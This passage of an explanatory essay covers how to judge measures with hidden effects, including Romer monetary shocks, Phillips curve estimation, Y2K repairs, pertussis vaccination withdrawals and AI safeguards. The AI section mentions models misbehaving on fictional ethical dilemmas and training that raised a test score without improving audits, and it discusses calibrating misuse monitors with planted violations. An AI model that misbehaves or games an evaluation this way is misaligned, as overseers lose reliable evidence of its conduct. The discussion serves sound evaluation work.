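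Ten episodes in 70 years are very few, so the Romers left out each in turn to check whether any single one was responsible for the results. The effect on output remained large and statistically significant every time. This check guards against one misread meeting, but not against a fault that several episodes share. The method assumes that whatever made policymakers dislike inflation did not also affect output later. An oil price rise could break this assumption by raising inflation, which provokes a tightening, and also reducing output directly. The method also relies on judgement, and with the fuller records the Romers added two shocks, in September 1958 and May 1981, that they had missed in their original study.

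A different method gives the results some support. *Does Monetary Policy Matter?*, an earlier paper by Fair with the same main title, compared the 1989 findings with those of a structural model, which represents the economy as a system of estimated equations. Both implied that monetary policy matters and that its effects build slowly, but the effects estimated by the narrative method were larger and lasted longer.

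The Romers found no shocks between 1988 and 2016, which they say is unsurprising because inflation was low and policy was careful. The narrative method therefore provides the least evidence about periods of good control, and anyone who applies its estimates to those years has to assume that the economy still responded as it had before.

Researchers can find smaller shocks for recent decades in financial market data. They measure how far interest rates move in the minutes around a Fed announcement, assuming that any movement is a surprise about policy. According to the Romers, one such series had a standard deviation of only 0.05 percentage points, which is very little variation for explaining movements in national output. Investors may also infer from a surprise rate rise that the Fed knows of unexpected strength in the economy. That strength could then raise growth after the announcement,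 making the rate rise look harmless or even helpful.

### The Phillips curve

The main modern argument about hidden effects concerns the *Phillips curve*, the relation in which high demand lowers unemployment and raises inflation. A common version is:

inflation = expected inflation − κ × (unemployment − natural rate) + supply shock

The natural rate is the level of unemployment at which demand pushes inflation neither up nor down, and κ is the slope of the curve. A supply shock raises or lowers inflation for some other reason, such as a change in the price of oil. *The Slope of the Phillips Curve* (Hazell, Herreño and colleagues, 2021) reproduces estimates by Stock and Watson, who assumed that people expect last year's inflation to continue. They estimated a slope of 0.67 for 1960 to 1983 but only 0.03 for 2000 to early 2019. Many economists concluded that the curve had flattened or disappeared.

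In 2019 Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro gave a reason to doubt this. Let p be the gap between inflation and its target, and g the gap between unemployment and the natural rate. If people expect inflation to be on target, the curve becomes p = −κg + ν, where ν is the supply shock. The central bank uses its interest rate to minimize p² + λg², where λ is the weight it gives to unemployment. It does this by keeping p equal to (λ/κ)g. Demand shocks then have no effect on either gap, because the bank offsets them completely. After a bad supply shock, it accepts some extra inflation and unemployment.

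If κ = 0.5 and λ = 0.25, a supply shock that would add 2 points to inflation leads the bank to let unemployment rise by 2 points. This takes 1 point off inflation and leaves it 1 point above target. An observer who plots many such episodes finds that each extra point of unemployment goes with half a point *more* inflation, although it actually lowers inflation by half a point. The bank's mistakes in offsetting demand shocks would help the observer, because they move the economy along the true curve. But if these mistakes moved unemployment as much as the responses to supply shocks did, the two patterns would cancel and the estimated slope would be zero. If the bank cared only about inflation, it would hold inflation at the target, and the curve would look flat whatever its true slope.

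National data have a second problem, which can make the curve look too steep. In the early 1980s the Fed under Paul Volcker raised interest rates sharply, unemployment soared and inflation fell. People also came to believe that the Fed would keep inflation low in future, and that belief lowers inflation directly. Hazell and colleagues report that long-run expected inflation fell by about 4 percentage points between 1981 and 1986, accounting for about two thirds of the fall in core inflation (which excludes food and energy). A regression that does not control for expectations attributes their effect on inflation to unemployment. Economists can try to control for them, but the national data contain too little independent variation, and reasonable choices of data and method give both positive and negative slopes.

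Regional data help with both problems. In a lecture, Nakamura (2022), one of Hazell's co-authors, imagined a recession in Texas but not in Illinois and asked how far inflation would fall in Texas relative to Illinois. The Fed sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it can't offset a slump in Texas alone. Changes in long-run expectations about Fed policy are common to both states, so they cancel in the comparison.

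The comparison still works only if Texas's recession didn't come from a local supply shock that also affects its prices. Hazell and colleagues therefore used changes in demand that began in other industries. An oil boom, for example, gives Texans more money to spend on restaurant meals. The researchers also built new price indexes for each state and focused on things people buy locally, because a company that charges the same price everywhere won't lower it for a recession in one state.

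They found that the curve was only about twice as steep before 1990 as afterwards. When they didn't adjust for changes common to all states, it looked 50 to 100 times steeper before 1990. The slope they estimated was small in both periods, and small enough to explain why inflation fell so little in the recession after 2008. McLeay and Tenreyro were right that a flat national curve could hide a real effect, but these estimates suggest that the effect was modest even when it was not hidden, and that the curve was much less steep in the Volcker years than it had appeared.

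A regional estimate can also be much larger than κ, because it measures how inflation responds to a rise in unemployment that people expect to last for a while, whereas κ measures the response to one quarter's unemployment with expected inflation held fixed. If nine tenths of the rise carries over from each quarter to the next, the regional estimate is about nine times κ, which helps to explain why earlier regional curves looked steeper than national ones.

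A regional slope also doesn't measure the whole effect of monetary policy. Comparing states removes everything they share, including any change in beliefs about the Fed's target, and changing those beliefs may be the most powerful way for policy to lower inflation. The Romers' estimates include that effect. This is one reason their shocks can lower inflation by about as many points as they raise unemployment, even though the regional curve implies a much smaller fall in inflation for the same rise in unemployment.

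### The tightening of 2022

The inflation that followed the pandemic led to the first candidate for a Romer shock in more than 30 years. Full transcripts of the Fed's 2022 meetings will not be public until 2028, so Romer and Romer relied on the published minutes. The Fed began raising rates in March, but in May its policymakers still expected inflation to fall while the labour market stayed strong. By July they were calling inflation unacceptably high and accepting the risk of a weaker economy. The Romers provisionally dated the shock to that month. In January 2023, they expected unemployment to rise gradually over the year if the historical pattern held. They thought the conventional effects of tight money would take at least another year to bring inflation down, though falling oil prices or a quick change in expectations could lower it sooner.

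Inflation fell sooner than the pattern implied, and with much less unemployment. Consumer prices rose by 9.1% in the year to June 2022 but by only 3.0% in the following year, and unemployment stayed below 4% throughout 2023. In the Phillips curve equation, a fading supply shock or a fall in expected inflation can lower inflation without any rise in unemployment. The tightening may also have held back demand that would otherwise have kept inflation high, in which case steady unemployment doesn't measure the Fed's effect. One episode isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, and the Romers' figures were averages over shocks with quite varied results. But the outcome is evidence against using those averages as a forecast, especially for inflation, which the Romers estimated least precisely.

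## Judging a safety measure that seems to do nothing

A central bank changes its policy often, so economists can at least look for changes that were not responses to the economy. Many safety measures stay the same for decades, and the harm they guard against may never happen. When it doesn't, people tend to decide that the danger was exaggerated, which is called the *preparedness paradox*. *The Prophet’s Paradox* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives the example of a critic who dismissed the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer because the predicted disaster never came. It never came partly because governments heeded the warnings and signed the Montreal Protocol, which cut the use of chemicals that destroy ozone.

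### A thermostat and a sea wall

The preparedness paradox and Friedman's thermostat both hide an effect, but they produce different data. With the thermostat, the furnace's fuel use rises and falls with the weather, so an observer at least has some variation to study.

A sea wall is the same height every day. If no flood comes, the records contain one height and no floods, so there is no variation to correlate. To learn whether the wall does anything, an engineer has to look at towns without one, look at the years before the town built it, or test it against artificial waves.

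Ten years without a flood are, by themselves, weak evidence that a flood wall works. Suppose an observer thinks three explanations are equally likely: there was never any danger; floods would come in 5% of years, but the wall stops them all; or floods come in 5% of years and the wall is useless. If the wall is useless, there is still a 60% chance of ten years without a flood. After those ten years, the observer should lower the probability that the wall is useless from 33% to 23% and raise each of the other two to 38%. Fifty years without a flood would lower the probability of a useless wall to about 4%. But the other two explanations would remain equally likely however long the record grew, because both predict no floods.

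### The year 2000 problem

The best-known dispute over why little went wrong is about the Y2K computer problem. Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved storage space by recording years as two digits, and many of their programs were still running in the 1990s. On 1 January 2000 such a program might read 00 as 1900, then reject a valid credit card, miscalculate somebody's age or stop altogether. Some programmers rewrote the dates with four digits, others made programs treat low numbers such as 05 as years after 2000, and many organisations replaced their systems. American government and business spent about $100 billion, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Worldwide estimates run from $200 billion to $500 billion or more. When the date came, no country suffered a serious breakdown.

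There were hundreds of smaller faults. One caused a one-day delay to $50 million of payments from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes a more serious fault in Britain, where a computer system used by nine hospitals got pregnant women's dates of birth wrong. More than 150 women received incorrect results from screening for Down's syndrome, and laboratories told some at high risk that they needed no further tests. Some repairs also caused problems, including one that left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

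The best evidence that the Y2K repairs prevented harm comes from tests, not from the quiet New Year. In 1997 Chrysler shut one of its car plants and turned the clocks there to 31 December 1999, and the security system wouldn't let anyone in or out. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. John Koskinen coordinated the American effort. In the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), he said that Los Angeles County had checked thousands of systems and estimated that about 60% would have stopped. He thought that without the previous two years' work, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened after the holiday.

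The clock tests are interventions, since someone set the date from outside while the system was unrepaired. Their results don't depend on how anyone interprets the quiet outcome. They are weaker evidence of how much harm a fault would have done, because a locked gate at a car plant might take an hour to fix or a week. Koskinen and Thomas also had reasons to think well of the repairs, since Koskinen was defending his own programme and Thomas had led the Y2K business of a large consultancy.

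In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argued that most of the money was wasted. Quiggin, an Australian economist, had a stake in the matter too, because he had predicted in 1999 that little would happen. He favoured repairing a few critical systems in advance and fixing the rest if they failed. His main evidence was that organisations that did little fared about as well as those that did a lot. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and a British task force advised travellers to avoid the country around the New Year. Italian courthouse computers got prisoners' dates wrong by a century, and the central court in Bari lost its data for 1999, but nothing vital failed. Small businesses, many of them unprepared, reported few problems. In early 1999 experts expected 2–3% of the chips inside machines to fail, but by the end of the year tests pointed to 0.001%.

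Countries that started late still made repairs. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which worked under United Nations auspices, reported that the cost of repairing a line of code fell from $1 or $2 in 1996 to a few pennies as automatic tools improved. Latecomers also learned what they could ignore. Koskinen recalled that it took about a year of testing to find out that lifts were safe, after which nobody else had to worry about them. Quiggin replied that if waiting was so cheap, Australia should have waited too. He may be right about Australia, but somebody had to start early to write the tools and test the lifts that latecomers relied on.

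Quiggin also thought the lack of critical failures in 1999 should have been enough to cast doubt on the need for more repairs. Many organisations had already entered their 2000 financial year, and the consultancy Gartner had expected 35% of failures to come in 1999. His best estimate for 2000 was therefore no critical failures, even without further repairs. This inference is reasonable for organisations that had made no repairs, but a quiet year at a bank that had already repaired its systems doesn't show whether the old ones would have failed.

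The two sides partly agree. Quiggin accepts that critical systems needed repair in advance, and Thomas accepts that suppliers and consultants, among others, exaggerated the threat. They disagree about how much it would have cost to leave everything else until it broke. Surveys before the New Year found that over 70% of companies had already had Y2K faults, nearly all unknown to the public, so faults were common but often quick to fix. The research firm IDC put the cost of the hype at $70 billion, about a fifth of its estimate of world spending on Y2K. The head of New Zealand's Y2K commission objected that IDC had reasoned from countries such as Russia and Vietnam, which depended much less on computers (Barton, *New Zealand Herald*).

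There is good evidence that large systems full of dates needed the Y2K work, and that much of the checking of ordinary equipment prevented nothing. How much of the money went to each is unknown. Quiggin noted in *Y2K*, 25 years later, that there had been almost no serious research on the costs and benefits.

Quiggin complained more broadly that advocates of full repair could not lose the argument, since they could always credit a quiet New Year to the repairs. Smith objected similarly to the thermostat argument. *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?* (Arthur, 2000) tells a parable about a German town that pays rat preventers a great deal before the year 1000, sees no rats, and calls the preventers to account.

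Such claims are unfalsifiable if the quiet outcome is the only evidence, because believers in the repairs and sceptics both predicted it. But the clock tests could have counted against the repairs, as Chrysler's would have if its plant had carried on as normal. Even in Arthur's parable, people had seen some rats in the town hall basement beforehand.

### Where whooping cough vaccination stopped

Nobody could rerun the year 2000 without the repairs. Vaccination against whooping cough, an infection most dangerous to young babies, comes closer to an experiment because several countries stopped or reduced it and later resumed. The preparedness paradox helps to explain why they cut back. According to Decker and Edwards (2021) in *Pertussis (Whooping Cough)*, worries about the vaccine's side effects grew in the early 1970s, particularly where vaccination had removed most of the disease and young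 parents and doctors had never seen it.

Japan stopped vaccinating infants and toddlers against pertussis in 1975, and reported cases rose from 206 in 1971 to more than 13,000 in 1979. In England and Wales, which had about 100,000 cases a year before vaccination, acceptance of the vaccine fell to 25% in the mid-1970s, and large outbreaks followed. According to *Investigating the pertussis resurgence in England and Wales*, coverage recovered as confidence returned, reaching 92% in 1992.

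Sweden withdrew its vaccine in 1979 because it seemed to work poorly, and introduced a new one in 1996. Martin, Galanis and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated number of reported vaccine-preventable disease cases averted*, give these figures:

| Period | Vaccine in the Swedish programme | Median reported cases per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1911–52 | None | 166.0 |
| 1953–78 | Old vaccine | 72.9 |
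| 1979–95 | None | 84.4 |
| 1996–2019 | New vaccine | 7.6 |

The effect of the withdrawal is hard to see in the median, which rose only from 72.9 to 84.4, because medians over such long periods hide the timing. People who already had immunity kept slowing the spread for some years after 1979. By 1991 the rate had reached 140, not far below its level before vaccination. Decker and Edwards report that incidence more than quadrupled after the withdrawal, which suggests that it had been well below 72.9 just before.

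A fall in disease after a vaccine arrives does not prove that the vaccine caused it, because housing and hygiene may have improved over the same decades. Martin and colleagues estimate that vaccination prevented about 609,000 reported cases of whooping cough in Sweden, but they assume that nothing else contributed. The return of the disease is much harder to explain by other causes. Living conditions did not suddenly get worse in Japan after 1975 or in Sweden after 1979. Whooping cough has epidemics every two to five years, but those cycles are a poor explanation for a 60-fold rise after vaccination ended. In all three countries, the disease declined again after vaccination resumed. Vaccination declined in Japan and Britain because of fear of side effects, not a change in the risk of infection, which makes those declines more like the policy shocks that the Romers looked for.

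### Safeguards on AI systems

Companies that develop AI models train them to refuse dangerous requests, and may also filter what users ask and monitor for misuse. A low count of incidents doesn't show whether any of this works. The count depends on how many people attempt something dangerous, how many attempts get past the safeguards, and how many of those the company discovers. Here are three ways a company could end up with three known incidents in a year:

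| Dangerous attempts | Attempts that succeed | Successes the company discovers |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 3 |

In the top row the safeguards are excellent, and in the middle row they do nothing. In the bottom row they stop nine attempts in ten, but the company is unaware of 297 failures. Counting attempts as well as incidents would distinguish the top row from the middle one. To rule out the bottom row, the company also needs to know how many incidents it misses. It could plant known violations among the conversations a monitor checks. If the monitor catches 80 of 100 planted cases and 40 real ones, there were probably about 50 real cases in total, provided the planted cases are no easier to spot than real ones.

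AI safeguards can also act like a thermostat. Suppose a company puts its strictest filters on its most capable models and tightens them whenever attackers find a new method. The number of incidents may then stay level while both the danger and the filtering grow. Someone comparing the company's models could even conclude that strict filters cause incidents, just as pressing the pedal seemed to slow the car when the driver underestimated hills.

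*Trust Is Gone: AI Safety Needs Individuals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses Y2K to illustrate the preparedness paradox in a discussion of AI safety. It attributes the belief that Y2K was a hoax to people not knowing how much effort had gone into preventing failures. Publishing a record of that effort is sensible, but it would not answer Quiggin, who knew how much Australia had spent and thought most of it wasted. People can work just as hard against a danger that doesn't exist, so the amount of effort doesn't show whether it prevented anything.

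Researchers can create the missing variation by training models in different ways and giving them the same test. Kutasov and colleagues did this in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), using older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped. When they trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its score improved, but its results in separate audits did not.

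This is much better evidence than a low incident count, because the researchers changed the training and observed the effect. It doesn't show how much harm the training prevents in use, because real tasks may seldom put a model in such a dilemma, or may do so in ways that don't resemble fiction. Other safeguards might also have caught the misbehaviour anyway. The audits also show why one test is not enough, since the direct training would have looked successful from the test score alone.

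### Questions to ask about a quiet record

1. *Does the measure respond to the danger?* If inspectors go more often to factories where accidents are likely, a comparison of inspections with accidents reveals little about whether inspections help. Look for factories that got more or fewer visits for some unrelated reason, such as an inspector's retirement.

2. *Is there independent evidence of the danger?* It has to come from somewhere other than the quiet period, such as a test on an unprotected system or a measurement of the hazard itself. It should also indicate how bad the harm would be and how easily people could repair it afterwards.

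3. *Has anyone seen the measure act?* Kind, in *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox*, imagines one civilisation that deflects asteroids and another that ignores them. If an impact would kill everyone, neither will ever have one on record. With a 1% chance of impact each year, 37% of careless civilisations would survive a century, all with spotless records. Only the careful civilisation would have a list of asteroids it had deflected. Such a list is useful only if the things on it were dangerous, since a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is active but prevents nothing.

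4. *What happened in places that lacked the measure, adopted it late or gave it up?* Check whether they were really unprotected. An unvaccinated child among vaccinated classmates may stay well because of their vaccinations. Allow enough time for old protection to wear off, and find out why the places differed in the first place.

5. *What result would show that the measure does nothing?* Supporters should answer before they know the result. If they would credit a quiet year to the measure and blame a bad year on having too little of it, incident counts can't test their claim. A company could say in advance that it will consider a filter useless if hired testers get dangerous answers as often with the filter on as with it off.
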